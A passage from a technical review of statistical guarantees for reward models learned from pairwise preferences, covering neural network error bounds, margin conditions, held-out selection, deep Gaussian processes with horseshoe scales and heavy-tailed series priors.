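|---|---|---|---|
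| 1/2 | 1,140 | about 17,000 | about 22 billion |
| 1 | 45,600 | about 43,000 | about 90 trillion |
| 2 | about 1 million | about 48,000 | about 50 quadrillion |

Luo and colleagues recommend these formulas as guidelines, but nobody could train the larger networks in the table. The constants come from a general theorem about how well networks approximate smooth functions, and much smaller networks may perform equally well. The constants also make the formulas prescribe larger networks for smoother rewards, although smoother functions are usually considered less complex. A smoother reward needs a smaller M, but (⌊β⌋ + 1)² and d^(⌊β⌋+1) grow much faster than M falls.

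An informal version of the theorem, earlier in the same paper, gives a width of order d^β and a depth of order √N. The width is too small, since for β = 1 the formal theorem needs d² rather than d. The depth seems to make knowledge of β unnecessary. Luo and colleagues justify it by noting that d is usually much larger than β, so the exponent d/(2d+4β) is close to 0.5. But if M grew like √N, the bound on the stochastic error, M/√N, would stay constant and the theorem would guarantee nothing. With d = 4,096 and β = 1, the exponent is 0.4998, and the bound shrinks as N grows only because this is slightly below 0.5.

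If a developer sets M using an assumed smoothness b instead of the true β, the same calculation gives a bound of N^(−min(b, β)/(d+2b)), which has the same form as the rate for a Gaussian prior with fixed smoothness α. With d = 10, N = 16,384 and constants ignored, assuming b = 1 when β = 2 raises the bound from 0.25 to 0.45. Assuming b = 2 when β = 1 raises it only from 0.45 to 0.50.

### Half of the minimax exponent

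Luo and colleagues use the shortfall in likelihood to bound the error in the reward. Because log g curves downward, the shortfall is at least a constant times the squared error of the reward, averaged over prompts and summed over answers. The squared error is therefore also of order N^(−β/(d+2β)). The best possible squared error in regression is of order N^(−2β/(d+2β)), so the exponent is half as large as it could be.

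The proof loses the other half before the conversion, in its bounds on both kinds of error. To bound the stochastic error, it approximates the whole class by a finite set of networks and applies Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average differs from its expectation. This gives an error of about √(complexity/N). Networks close to r* have nearly the same log-likelihood as r* on every comparison, so the difference between the log-likelihoods fluctuates less. A sharper argument would use this to get an error of about complexity/N. With a complexity of 100 and 10,000 comparisons, the first formula gives 0.1 and the second gives 0.01.

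The likelihood l is flat at r*, where it has its maximum, so a small approximation error e in the reward lowers it by only about e², whereas the proof assumes a drop proportional to e. Squaring both error bounds doubles the exponent but leaves the value of M that balances them unchanged, so the depth in the theorem is already of the right order for the minimax rate.

A later theorem attains the full exponent in a related problem. *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies competitors who each have a fixed strength plus a smooth effect of circumstances, such as a tennis player's age. A network of explicit size estimates the smooth effect with a root-mean-square error of order N^(−β/(2β+d)) + √(n/N), up to logarithms, where n is the number of competitors. The extra term comes from the n separate strengths. It is small when competitors meet often, but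 it exceeds 1 when each appears only once, as most answers in preference data do.

The 2025 theorem has a similar difficulty with its menu of answers. It requires comparisons that connect all the answers well, and a single answer that appears in only one comparison makes the bound useless. Even with ideal coverage, the bound on squared error grows like the number of answers to the power 3/2, and it is about 700 times as large for 100 answers as for two. A language model can write almost any number of answers, and the theorem doesn't use an embedding to share information between them.

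### The margin condition

A reward model can be inaccurate and still choose the best answer, provided that the best answer is clearly ahead. Luo and colleagues express this with a margin condition. For every other answer, the share of prompts on which the best answer's probability of winning is within t of one half must be at most

c · t^(m/(1−m)), for all t between 0 and 1/2,

where c is a constant and m, between 0 and 1, is the margin coefficient. If the winning probability is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, then m = 1/2 and c = 2, and the best answer is within five percentage points of a tie on 10% of prompts. With m = 0.8 and c = 16, this happens on at most one prompt in 10,000.

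They measure performance by regret, which in their setting is the average true reward lost by choosing the answer that the network scores highest. Up to logarithms, their bound is of order

N^(−β/((d+2β)(3−2m))).

The proof divides prompts by the true reward gap between the best answer and the runner-up. When the gap is at most η, the proof assumes that a wrong choice loses at most η in reward, and the margin condition limits how many such prompts there are. When the gap is larger, a wrong choice requires a reward error of more than η. The share of prompts with such an error is at most about the squared error divided by η². Choosing η to balance the two contributions gives a regret of (squared error)^(1/(3−2m)).

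This step is also looser than necessary. On prompts with a large gap, the proof assumes that each mistake costs the maximum possible reward. But a wrong choice cannot cost more than the total reward error on that prompt, because the network must have misjudged the two answers by at least the true difference between them. With this correction, the contribution from large gaps is the squared error divided by η, and the regret is (squared error)^(1/(2−m)). At m = 0 the exponent rises from 1/3 to 1/2. For d = 10 and β = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, halving the bound on regret takes the following multiples of the original data:

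| Margin coefficient m | Published bound | With the corrected cost of mistakes | With the minimax squared error as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 billion | 17 million | 4,096 |
| 1/2 | 17 million | 262,000 | 512 |
| close to 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 64 |

The margin condition makes a large difference in every column because it makes errors in the estimated reward less harmful, but it does not make the estimate more accurate. A network with this guarantee may choose well from a set of answers and still give poor estimates of how much better one answer is than another.

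### What the simulations test

Luo and colleagues tested their theory on simulated comparisons between two answers. The true reward of one answer was 2 sin(4z), where z is a random weighted sum of the sines of ten prompt features, and the other answer's reward was the negative of this. They trained networks with widths from 4 to 4,096, depths from 3 to 13, and between 64 and about 20 million parameters. Each network had 16,384 comparisons for training, 8,192 for evaluation and 16,384 for testing, and they repeated the experiment 50 times.

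Under both Bradley-Terry and Thurstone choices, regret fell at first as the networks grew and then rose again. A wide range of sizes came close to the lowest regret, which Luo and colleagues take as evidence that networks adapt to unknown complexity and that developers don't need to know β precisely. The conclusion about β is reasonable for these rewards, but the experiment doesn't establish adaptation, because all three reward functions they tried, including the sine reward, have derivatives of every order. Testing adaptation would require comparing smooth rewards with rough ones. These rewards also depend on the prompt only through the single number z, which makes them much easier to learn than a typical function of ten inputs.

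In another experiment, they varied the quality of the labels, using a network of depth 4 and width 64. They replaced the true choice probability with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6 in 10% to 80% of the comparisons. As the share of ambiguous labels grew, regret on clean test data rose and varied more between repetitions.

At 80% corruption, an answer that should win 95% of the time wins only 59% of the time. Its lead over an even split is one fifth as large, so detecting that lead takes roughly 25 times as many comparisons. By that measure, the 16,384 training comparisons were only as informative as about 650 clean ones.

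### A condition on lopsided comparisons

Sun and colleagues avoid the fixed menu by applying one network to the embedding of any prompt and answer. In their theorem, they measure the error in predicted choice probabilities by a truncated Kullback-Leibler risk, which is the expected logarithm of the ratio of true to predicted probability, with the logarithm capped at a constant B so that one overconfident prediction cannot make the risk infinite.

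Their main condition, the small value bound, limits how often a comparison is nearly certain. The probability that either answer's chance of winning is t or less must be at most C·t^q, for constants C and q. This concerns the opposite end of the scale from the margin condition, and data in which the better answer always wins between 60% and 90% of the time satisfy both. With n comparisons, a network of depth L has a risk of order

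n^(−(1+q)β/((1+q)β+d)) · L (log n)².

At q = 1, the exponent of n is minimax for squared error and twice the one that Luo and colleagues obtain. Any bounded reward satisfies the condition with q = 1 if C is large enough, and C = 404 is enough for reward differences of up to 6. However, L must be at least of order log n, so the logarithmic factor is (log n)³ or more, which is about 900 at n = 16,384. The theorem therefore gives a good rate for very large samples but no useful bound at n = 16,384.

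The network size depends on β again. Every hidden layer must have a width of at least about n^(d/((1+q)β+d)), and the number of non-zero parameters must be about log n times that. With d = 10, q = 1 and n = 16,384, this means about 32,000 non-zero parameters for β = 1 and 10,000 for β = 2, ignoring constants. In the theorem, extra width does no harm as long as the number of non-zero parameters is right. The right number therefore has to be discovered, and ordinary training does not fix it in advance.

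Sun and colleagues allow for imperfect training, as long as the fit is close enough to that of the best network in the class. Their experiments use real prompts and language-model answers, but the labels come from existing reward models, not people. With 40,000 comparisons, Bradley-Terry networks did better than ordinary classifiers when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, while the classifiers lost less accuracy as errors became more common. The best training method can therefore depend on label noise as well as smoothness.

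### A bound without smoothness

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error in the network's parameters without using smoothness. It proves that with p parameters and n comparisons, this error is of order √(p/n). The bound goes to zero as the data grow, whereas an earlier bound for nonlinear rewards did not. Another version of the new bound depends on the fitted parameters instead of the unknown true ones, so it is useful for deciding what data to collect next.

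The bound needs no measure of the function class's complexity, but it assumes that some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the true reward exactly. This leaves no approximation error, so the question of how large the network should be does not arise. The number of parameters, p, still matters, and √(p/n) is about 35 for the largest network in the simulations by Luo and colleagues.

A further condition rules out most networks in use. For each comparison, Chen and colleagues take the gradient of the reward difference, which lists how much that difference changes as each parameter changes. These gradients must span the parameter space, meaning that the smallest eigenvalue of their average outer product must be positive. This is impossible when there are more parameters than comparisons. The condition also fails for standard networks of rectified linear units, which replace negative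 values with zero, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves every reward unchanged. No amount of data can therefore determine those weights individually.

Chen and colleagues trained an 84-parameter reward model for a simulated running robot, using preferences derived from the simulator's built-in reward. Accuracy was 73.4% after an initial 100 comparisons. Adding 50 trajectories raised it to 77.4% when they were chosen at random and to 96.4% when they were chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue. This is encouraging evidence for the data-collection method in a small model, but it doesn't show how to choose the size of a large one.

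### Choosing the size on held-out comparisons

In practice, developers can avoid estimating β by using a simple form of cross-validation, in which they train networks of several sizes and keep the one that best predicts a held-out set of comparisons. They can also use early stopping, saving the network at intervals during training and keeping the version with the best held-out performance. This limits effective complexity through training time, even when the number of parameters is fixed.

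The size of the held-out set limits how small a difference this method can detect. A model with 70% accuracy on 2,000 held-out pairs has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/2,000), or about one percentage point. Comparing two models on the same pairs is somewhat more precise, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference. If two models of nearly equal accuracy disagree on 10% of pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points. At that rate of disagreement, it would take about 16,000 held-out pairs for a half-point difference to equal two standard errors.

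Accuracy also leaves out much of the information in a reward model. Doubling every reward makes the model's predictions more confident, which changes the log-likelihood but not the accuracy. Held-out log-likelihood is therefore a better criterion when the size of reward differences matters.

In principle, a developer can use held-out data to get the adaptation that the theorem of Luo and colleagues lacks. Suppose the developer fits K networks to half the comparisons and selects the one with the highest log-likelihood on the other half. If rewards are bounded, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the selected network's expected log-likelihood is at most about √((log K)/N) below that of the best candidate. This bound is smaller than N^(−β/(d+2β)) for every β, because β/(d+2β) is always below one half. If the candidates include the prescribed size for each value on a fine grid of β, the selected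 network achieves the theorem's rate even though the developer doesn't know β. When d is greater than 2β, the bound is small enough even for the minimax rate.

This is only a sketch, and Luo and colleagues do not prove it. It also relies on maximising the likelihood exactly for every candidate, including networks as large as those in the table above. The guarantee is loose at realistic sample sizes. With 20 candidates and 2,000 held-out pairs, the same inequality ensures only that, with 95% confidence, the selected model's accuracy is within about eight percentage points of the best candidate's. Fitting 20 networks of similar size takes about 20 times as much computation as fitting one.

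The argument applies to the selection step of early stopping, so the version with the best held-out performance will be nearly as good as the best one saved. But a proof of adaptation would also have to show that, for each β, training passes close to a network with the minimax error. Luo and colleagues' theory does not cover training, and Sun and colleagues assume that it ends near the best fit.

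Held-out comparisons also measure performance only on the kinds of pairs they contain. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reports an experiment in which linear reward models on language-model embeddings were trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four real preference data sets, then tested on the test set of one of them, UltraFeedback. Differences in learned reward margins did not fully explain the differences in accuracy. Accuracy also depended on how well the training comparisons connected to those in the test set. Two of the data sets emphasised safety, while UltraFeedback covered general instructions. Four data sets are too few to establish a general rule, but a network size that looks best on held-out safety comparisons may not be best for general requests.

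## Deep Gaussian processes with horseshoe length scales

With ten or more inputs, Gaussian processes and neural networks both learn slowly unless the reward has structure beyond smoothness. One candidate is compositional structure, where the reward is a chain of steps that each use only a few inputs. Deep Gaussian processes build such chains into the prior, and recent theory shows that, at least in regression, they can adapt to the structure and the smoothness simultaneously.

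### A reward built in steps

Suppose a reward depends on ten attributes of an answer. One step combines accuracy and sourcing into reliability, another combines clarity and brevity into readability, and three more steps combine the remaining six attributes in pairs. Later steps combine these five intermediate scores, two at a time, until only the reward is left. All ten attributes affect the reward, but no step has more than two inputs.

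In general, a compositional function has the form

f = h_q ∘ … ∘ h_1 ∘ h_0,

where h_0 acts on the original inputs and each later h acts on the output of the one before. Layer i produces several numbers, each of which is a β_i-smooth function of at most t_i of the layer's inputs. Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber (2021), in *Posterior contraction for deep Gaussian process priors*, give the minimax rate for regression on such functions, up to logarithmic factors, as the largest over all layers of

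n^(−β_i α_i/(2β_i α_i + t_i)),

where α_i is the product of min(β, 1) over the later layers. If every step has smoothness 2, every α_i is 1 and the rate in the example is n^(−2/(4+2)), or about 0.046 at n = 10,000, ignoring constants. A method that uses only the smoothness of the whole function faces ten inputs and a rate of n^(−2/(4+10)), or about 0.27. It would need about two billion observations to reach 0.046.

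The factors α_i account for rough steps late in the chain. If the final step has smoothness 1/2, an error of ε in its inputs can become an error of about √ε in the reward. Here the rough step raises the rate from 0.046 to about 0.22.

A step with many inputs does not worsen the exponent if it is smooth enough. Addition has derivatives of every order, so a sum of ten functions, each with smoothness 2 and depending on one attribute, has a rate of n^(−2/5), or about 0.025 for n = 10,000. A single Gaussian process cannot in general take advantage of this additive structure, as Giordano, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber proved for functions of a similar form.

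### Stacking Gaussian processes

A deep Gaussian process is a random function made by feeding the outputs of some Gaussian processes into others. To imitate the ten-attribute reward, one would draw five independent random functions of the ten attributes, then three random functions of those five outputs, then two functions of those three outputs, and then one function of the last two. Each layer is Gaussian given its inputs, but the composition is not.

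The extra layers also allow uneven smoothness. If an inner function is steep in one region and nearly flat elsewhere, the composed function varies quickly in that region and slowly elsewhere, as if its length scale changed from place to place. But composition can also make functions much rougher. A typical path of Brownian motion, a standard rough Gaussian process, has smoothness just below 1/2, and composing two such paths gives smoothness of only about 1/4.

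*Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024) describes the basic deep Gaussian process, which only stacks Gaussian processes, as not yet flexible enough to adapt to arbitrary structures and smoothness levels. To adapt, the prior must also allow for uncertainty about which inputs each step uses and how smooth that step is.

### A prior on the structure itself

Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber deal with this uncertainty by drawing a structure at random: the number of layers, the number of units in each, the inputs each unit uses, and a smoothness for each layer. Given the structure, they draw a Gaussian process of matching smoothness for every unit.

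Two restrictions keep the prior under control. To prevent wild compositions, they condition each Gaussian process to stay between −1 and 1 and close to the set of β_i-smooth functions whose size and derivatives satisfy a known bound K. To prevent overfitting, they multiply the prior weight of each structure by

exp(−nε² − exp(exp(N))),

where ε is the rate for that structure and N is its number of nodes, counting the original inputs and the final output.

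In regression with Gaussian noise, the resulting posterior contracts at the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors. The function's structure and smoothness need not be known in advance, except that the smoothness must lie in a known range. The posterior also doesn't have to recover the true structure. If a function has several decompositions, the theorem gives the fastest of their rates. This is convenient for rewards, since we wouldn't expect people's judgements to have only one correct breakdown into steps.

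The theorem requires impractically large samples to allow for structures with many nodes. It implies that the posterior concentrates on structures with at most log(2 log n) nodes, which is less than three at n = 10,000. The ten-attribute example has 21 nodes, and log(2 log n) reaches 21 only when n has about 286 million digits. Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber note that a known upper limit on the number of nodes would make the double exponential unnecessary.

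Computation is the other difficulty. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, so there are 45⁵, or about 185 million, ways to assign a pair to each of the five units in the first layer alone. Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber suggest removing structures that give no better rate than a simpler one, or starting with small structures and enlarging only the promising ones. They regard their method as a proof of concept and don't consider it easy to implement.

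### Horseshoe scales

Castillo and Randrianarisoa (2024), in *Deep Horseshoe Gaussian Processes*, replace the random choice of inputs with continuous scales. Every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, and its Gaussian process has the kernel

K(s, t) = exp(−Σ A_j² (s_j − t_j)²).

Each A_j is an inverse length scale, so a value of zero would make the function constant in input j. The model clips the values passed between layers to the range from −1 to 1, so that the next layer always receives valid inputs.

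The scales come independently from a half-horseshoe distribution. One first draws ξ from a half-Cauchy distribution, which has density 2/(π(1 + ξ²)) for positive ξ, and then takes A as the absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation τξ. Averaging over ξ gives the density

π_τ(a) = ∫ [2/(√(2π) τξ)] exp(−a²/(2τ²ξ²)) · [2/(π(1 + ξ²))] dξ, for a > 0,

with the integral over all positive ξ. The density is infinite at zero and falls only like 1/a² for large a. With τ = 1, about 3% of draws are below 0.01 and about 0.5% are above 100. An exponential distribution with mean 1 puts 1% below 0.01 and practically nothing above 100.

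The pole at zero is useful because an input's scale doesn't have to be exactly zero for the input to have almost no effect. If A_j = 0.01, moving input j across its whole range typically changes the function by 0.03, compared with a prior standard deviation of 1. Castillo and Randrianarisoa call this the freezing of paths. They prove that the posterior for a single Gaussian process contracts at the minimax rate for d* inputs, up to logarithmic factors, if each irrelevant input has a scale of 1/√n and each relevant one has a scale of n^(1/(2β+d*)), where d* is the number of relevant inputs. With n = 10,000, two relevant inputs and β = 2, these scales are 0.01 and 4.6.

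Those values depend on the unknown smoothness and on which inputs matter, so the scales need a prior that meets the same exp(−nε²) requirement as van der Vaart and van Zanten's random length scale. When the number of inputs is fixed, both horseshoe and exponential priors meet it. Castillo and Randrianarisoa find this surprising for the exponential prior, because it puts no special weight near zero.

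The horseshoe has a clear advantage when there are many inputs. For a function that depends on 2 of 4,096 inputs, with β = 2 and n = 10,000, the proof requires each of the other 4,094 scales to be below about 1/(d√n), where d is the number of inputs. Exponential scales with mean 1 satisfy this with probability about exp(−53,000). The resulting error bound is above 2, which is useless for a function between −1 and 1. Under a horseshoe with τ near 1/(d²√n), requiring nearly all scales to be tiny reduces the probability very little, and the heavy tail still gives the two relevant scales a joint probability of about exp(−48). The corresponding error is about 0.07, ignoring constants. Under an exponential distribution concentrated as closely around zero, the probability of a single scale being as large as 4.6 would be about exp(−8 billion).

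A horseshoe prior could help with the overfitting in Chu and Ghahramani's 27-feature experiment, because they fitted the separate length scales without a prior that favoured switching features off. Nobody has yet shown that it would have improved their result.

### What the deep theorem guarantees

The full prior stacks these processes in layers. Castillo and Randrianarisoa prove that its tempered posterior contracts at the largest over all layers of

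(log n)^(α_i β_i(1+t_i)/(2α_i β_i+t_i)) · n^(−α_i β_i/(2α_i β_i+t_i)).

This is the minimax rate apart from the power of log n. The prior does not depend on the smoothness, the number of inputs per step or which inputs those are. It also does not require Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber's known bound K or smoothness range.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The data are numerical measurements of the function with independent Gaussian noise of known variance, at randomly sampled inputs. They are not comparisons.
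- The true function must have a compositional form whose steps are all bounded and smooth.
- The depth and width may have a prior that gives every combination positive probability. They may also be fixed, provided that they are at least as large as the true ones.
- The posterior is tempered, with a fixed power ρ below 1.

Fixing a generous depth and width is attractive because it removes the need to search over architectures. Castillo and Randrianarisoa call this a form of benign overfitting, since the extra layers and units don't change the rate. They also note that it resembles current practice, where users typically fix two or three layers in advance.

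The guarantee is weak at realistic sample sizes. In the ten-attribute example the logarithmic factor is log n, which raises the rate at n = 10,000 from 0.046 to 0.43. With this factor included and constants ignored, the bound reaches 0.046 at about 60 million observations. The proof also multiplies the rate by a constant that is at least 768 for this four-layer structure, so the bound needs more than a trillion observations to drop below 2, the largest possible error between functions with values from −1 to 1. The posterior may do far better than the bound, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it does at n = 10,000.

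A second version of the theorem lets the number of original inputs grow as any power of n, if τ in the first layer is 1/(d²n). But each first-layer step can then use at most slightly fewer than √(log n) of those inputs, and √(log n) is only about three at n = 10,000. The widths of the later layers must stay fixed.

Tempering itself increases the error only modestly. In regression, using ρ = 1/2 is equivalent to assuming that the noise variance is twice its true value, which typically halves the effective sample size and would raise the error in the example by about 26%. Castillo and Randrianarisoa use tempering because the standard theory for ordinary posteriors requires a set of functions that has limited complexity but contains nearly all the prior probability. Such sets are hard to construct for a deep Gaussian process, so Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber had to restrict the paths.

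Castillo and Randrianarisoa extend their results to the ordinary posterior, but only by adding an unusual prior on the noise variance σ², a Gamma distribution with shape (1 − b)n/2 + 1 and rate b, for some b between 0 and 1. This prior cancels part of the likelihood's factor (σ²)^(−n/2), leaving (σ²)^(−bn/2). The estimated noise variance is therefore about 1/b times the true one, so the extension is close to tempering. They conjecture that the ordinary posterior also achieves the optimal rate with the original prior.

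### Can anyone sample the posterior?

All these results describe an exact posterior, which a developer would have to compute. Castillo and Randrianarisoa simplified the prior partly to make that easier, but their paper is theoretical and reports no simulations. They say the R package *deepgp* can already sample tempered posteriors with exponential scales if the user enters a noise variance of σ²/ρ. Horseshoe scales would require changes to the code, which they expect to be possible.

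Fitting the model still takes a lot of computation. With layers of five, three, two and one units, the ten-attribute model contains 11 Gaussian processes and 73 scales. Without approximations, updating each process takes on the order of n³ operations, so one pass through the model at n = 10,000 takes about 10^13 operations, and a sampler needs thousands of passes. The package reduces the computation with the Vecchia approximation, which makes each value depend directly on only a few others. But Castillo and Randrianarisoa leave guarantees for approximate posteriors to future work.

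The search may still be hard when continuous scales replace a choice among structures. The 185 million pairings in the first layer still correspond to different regions of the space of scales. To move between pairings, a sampler has to shrink some scales by a factor of several hundred and enlarge others, perhaps in several units at once. If the sampler stays near a poor pairing, its output does not represent the posterior in the theorem.

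The horseshoe can also give the posterior a funnel shape that is hard to sample or approximate reliably. *Model Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks via Horseshoe Priors* (Ghosh and Doshi-Velez, 2017) uses it to set the scale of all the weights entering a unit of a neural network. The funnel arises because the weights can vary only within a narrow range when the scale is small but widely when it is large. Ghosh and Doshi-Velez write each weight as the scale multiplied by an independent standard normal variable and estimate the two separately, which noticeably improved their approximation. A similar change of variables is possible in a deep Gaussian process, but there the scales are part of the kernel, so each new value requires recomputing a large matrix.

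According to a 2026 paper by Agapiou and colleagues, deep Gaussian processes adapt to more kinds of structure than ordinary ones, but under the available theory, users must still estimate hyperparameters or give them a prior. Agapiou and colleagues instead look for priors that adapt with fixed scales, so that users have no hyperparameters to estimate.

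## Heavy-tailed priors on the coefficients of a function

One way to avoid estimating hyperparameters is to write the function as a sum of standard curves and give each coefficient a prior with heavier tails than a Gaussian. Such a prior can adapt to unknown smoothness even though its scales are the same for every data set. Most of the proofs concern regression with one input. One theorem covers yes-or-no labels, and none of the work uses human comparisons. "Heavy-tailed" here describes the prior on the function, not the errors in a fitted reward model.

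### Why heavy tails help a single coefficient

A series prior has the form

f(x) = Σ f_k φ_k(x), with f_k = σ_k ζ_k.

The fixed curves φ_k form a basis, the σ_k are fixed scales that shrink as k grows, and the ζ_k are independent draws from one distribution.

In the white-noise model with n = 10,000, the noise in each measured coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.01. Suppose one coefficient has a prior scale of 0.001 and a measured value of 0.1. With a Gaussian prior, the posterior mean is the measured value times a fixed factor, about 0.01 here, which gives about 0.001. With a Cauchy prior of the same scale, the posterior mean is about 0.098.

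The two priors lead to different explanations of the measurement. If it is pure noise, the error is ten standard deviations from zero, where the likelihood is exp(−50), or about 2 × 10^−22, times its peak. If the coefficient is really near 0.1, it is 100 standard deviations from zero under the Gaussian prior, where the density is exp(−5,000) times its peak, so noise is the better explanation. Under the Cauchy prior, the density at 0.1 is about one ten-thousandth of its peak, so a large coefficient is far more plausible than a ten-sigma error.

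| Measured value | Posterior mean, Gaussian prior | Posterior mean, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| 0.03 | 0.0003 | 0.012 |
| 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.045 |
| 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.098 |

Both priors shrink small measurements almost to zero, but only the Cauchy prior leaves large ones nearly unchanged. It behaves much like thresholding, except that it never sets a coefficient exactly to zero.

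The prior scale also matters much less for a Cauchy prior than for a Gaussian one. With a scale of 0.001, the Cauchy posterior switches from shrinking measurements to keeping them at about three noise standard deviations. If the scale is a thousand times smaller, the switch moves only to about five, while the Gaussian estimate for a measurement of 0.1 falls from 0.001 to about 10^−9. A Cauchy prior penalises a large coefficient by the logarithm of the ratio of its size to the scale, whereas a Gaussian prior penalises it by the square of that ratio.

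### One scaling for every smoothness

Agapiou and Castillo (2023), in *Heavy-tailed Bayesian nonparametric adaptation*, build a prior for whole functions on this effect. The ζ_k have a symmetric density that decreases away from zero and has roughly polynomial tails, as Student distributions do. They consider two sequences of scales:

σ_k = k^(−1/2−α) and σ_k = exp(−(log k)²).

The first sequence has a prior smoothness α, which the user must choose. The second shrinks faster than any power of k, so it suits functions smoother than any the theorem needs to cover. The *Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* explain that the prior is always too smooth by design, and that its heavy tails let the posterior pick up the detail that is really there. For example, when β = 1 and n = 10,000, about 22 coefficients are worth fitting. The second sequence gives the 22nd coefficient a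 scale of 0.00007, although a function with β = 1 can have a coefficient of about 0.01 there.

But the scales must not shrink too quickly. Let K be the number of coefficients worth fitting. Under a Cauchy prior, allowing the kth coefficient to be large multiplies the prior probability by roughly σ_k, which adds roughly log(1/σ_k) to the negative log of the prior probability. The proof requires these terms to total at most about K, up to logarithmic factors. If σ_k = exp(−(log k)²), the total is about K(log K)², which worsens the rate by only a logarithmic factor. If σ_k = exp(−k), the total is about K²/2, which worsens the rate by a power of n.

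Agapiou and Castillo prove that, in the white-noise model, the second sequence gives the minimax rate up to a logarithmic factor for every β > 0. They measure smoothness by requiring Σ k^(2β) f_k² to be bounded, a version of the Hölder condition that averages over the domain. The theorem applies to the ordinary posterior and needs no hyperparameter. The first sequence gives the same guarantee only if α is at least β.

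Their bound needs only the first power of the logarithm. At β = 1 and n = 10,000, this factor raises the rate from 0.046 to about 0.43. Part of this loss is unavoidable for adaptive methods that treat the coefficients independently. They cite a result of Cai (2008) that, for some β, the rate of any such method is no better than (log n/n)^(β/(2β+1)), which is about 0.10 for the same β and n.

The same prior, with a wavelet basis, also achieves nearly the minimax rate for the largest error at any point. Agapiou and Castillo note that priors with a random number of terms, like Shen and Ghosal's, generally don't achieve this rate, even though they adapt when the error is averaged over the domain. The difference could matter for reward models, because an algorithm that searches for high-scoring answers may find a small region where the score is much too high.

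A Student variable is a Gaussian with a random variance, so the prior is equivalent to a Gaussian series with a separate hidden hyperparameter for every coefficient. Agapiou and Castillo accept this equivalence but point out that it doesn't explain the adaptation. The Laplace distribution, with density proportional to exp(−|x|), is also a mixture of Gaussians, but series with Laplace coefficients do not adapt optimally. Even Student coefficients fail if the scales shrink too slowly.

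### Yes-or-no labels

Binary classification is the setting in Agapiou and Castillo's work closest to reward modelling, because a comparison has two possible outcomes. They put the series prior on a function f and use the logistic function to turn the values of f into label probabilities. If each input represented a pair of answers, f would be the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model.

Their theorem says that the tempered posterior adapts to the smoothness of f. With the second sequence of scales and polynomial tails, the rate is

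(log n)^(2β/(2β+1)) · n^(−β/(2β+1)),

or about 0.20 for β = 1 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants. The result allows several inputs, but β then describes how quickly the ordered coefficients shrink. For a function of d inputs, that corresponds to the usual smoothness divided by d, so high dimension slows learning as much as before.

The guarantee is weaker than the one for regression in three ways. It covers only tempered posteriors. It bounds the average error in the label probabilities rather than in f, and large reward differences are hard to recover from probabilities. It also covers only functions whose smoothness is fairly even, which excludes rewards with sudden jumps.

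Tempering serves the same purpose here as for deep Gaussian processes, because heavy tails also make it hard to construct the sets of functions that the standard proof for ordinary posteriors requires. In the white-noise model, Agapiou and Castillo avoid the problem by calculating the posterior of each coefficient separately. They can't do this with binary labels, because each label depends on all the coefficients. They conjecture that the ordinary posterior adapts too, and in their simulations it behaved almost identically to a tempered one with a power near 0.9.

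They also simulated classification with one input and a true f of smoothness just under 2, using 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 labels. They compared three wavelet priors: a Gaussian with α = 5, a Cauchy with the same scales, and a Cauchy with scales that shrink faster than any power. As in a matching experiment on density estimation, the Gaussian prior fitted poorly and both Cauchy priors fitted well, although α was far too large. Powers of 0.6 and 0.2 gave similar fits with more variability. These results are encouraging for binary data, but the labels came from a known smooth function of one input, whereas real preferences depend on many inputs and differ between people.

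### How the rate depends on the tail

Polynomial tails are very heavy, and Gaussian tails are too light. In their 2026 paper, Agapiou and colleagues study what happens in between. They give the ζ_k a density proportional to

exp(−|x|^p / p),

where p = 2 is the Gaussian, p = 1 is the Laplace distribution, and smaller values of p have heavier tails. The scales are k^(−1/2−α). In the white-noise model, they prove that the tempered posterior contracts at rate

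n^(−β/(2β + p(α−β) + 1)) when α is above β.

The formula for the rate comes from balancing the prior's exponent against the truncation error. A β-smooth function can have a kth coefficient of about k^(−1/2−β), which is k^(α−β) times the prior scale. The prior's negative exponent for such a coefficient is therefore about k^(p(α−β)), and the total over the first K coefficients is about K^(1+p(α−β)). The proof allows a total of nε². Keeping only the first K terms leaves an error of ε = K^(−β), so the largest K allowed satisfies K^(1+p(α−β)) = nK^(−2β). Solving for K gives the rate.

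For β = 1 and α = 3, ignoring constants:

| Tail p | Coefficients recovered at n = 10,000 | Error at n = 10,000 | Observations needed for an error of 0.046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Gaussian) | about 4 | 0.27 | 2 billion |
| 1 (Laplace) | about 6 | 0.16 | 4.6 million |
| 1/2 | 10 | 0.10 | 215,000 |
| 1/4 | about 14 | 0.07 | 46,000 |
| Best possible | about 22 | 0.046 | 10,000 |

Earlier work had proved the same formula for p between 1 and 2 but left open whether it could be improved. Agapiou and colleagues show that it can't be improved for p ≤ 1. They take a function whose kth coefficient is proportional to k^(−1/2−β) and prove that the posterior probability of an error below a small fixed fraction of the rate tends to zero. This lower bound holds for both the ordinary and the tempered posterior. The Gaussian rate is also sharp, and they expect similar arguments to work for p between 1 and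 2.

The lower bound arises because the prior pulls nonzero coefficients towards zero. In the example, the seventh coefficient has a true value of 0.054, more than five noise standard deviations from zero. Under the Laplace prior, its most probable value is the measurement minus 1/(nσ_7), or zero if that is negative. Since 1/(nσ_7) is 0.091, the most probable value is zero for a typical measurement, even though the coefficient is plainly visible in the data. With p = 1/4, the most probable value is only about 0.005 below the measurement.

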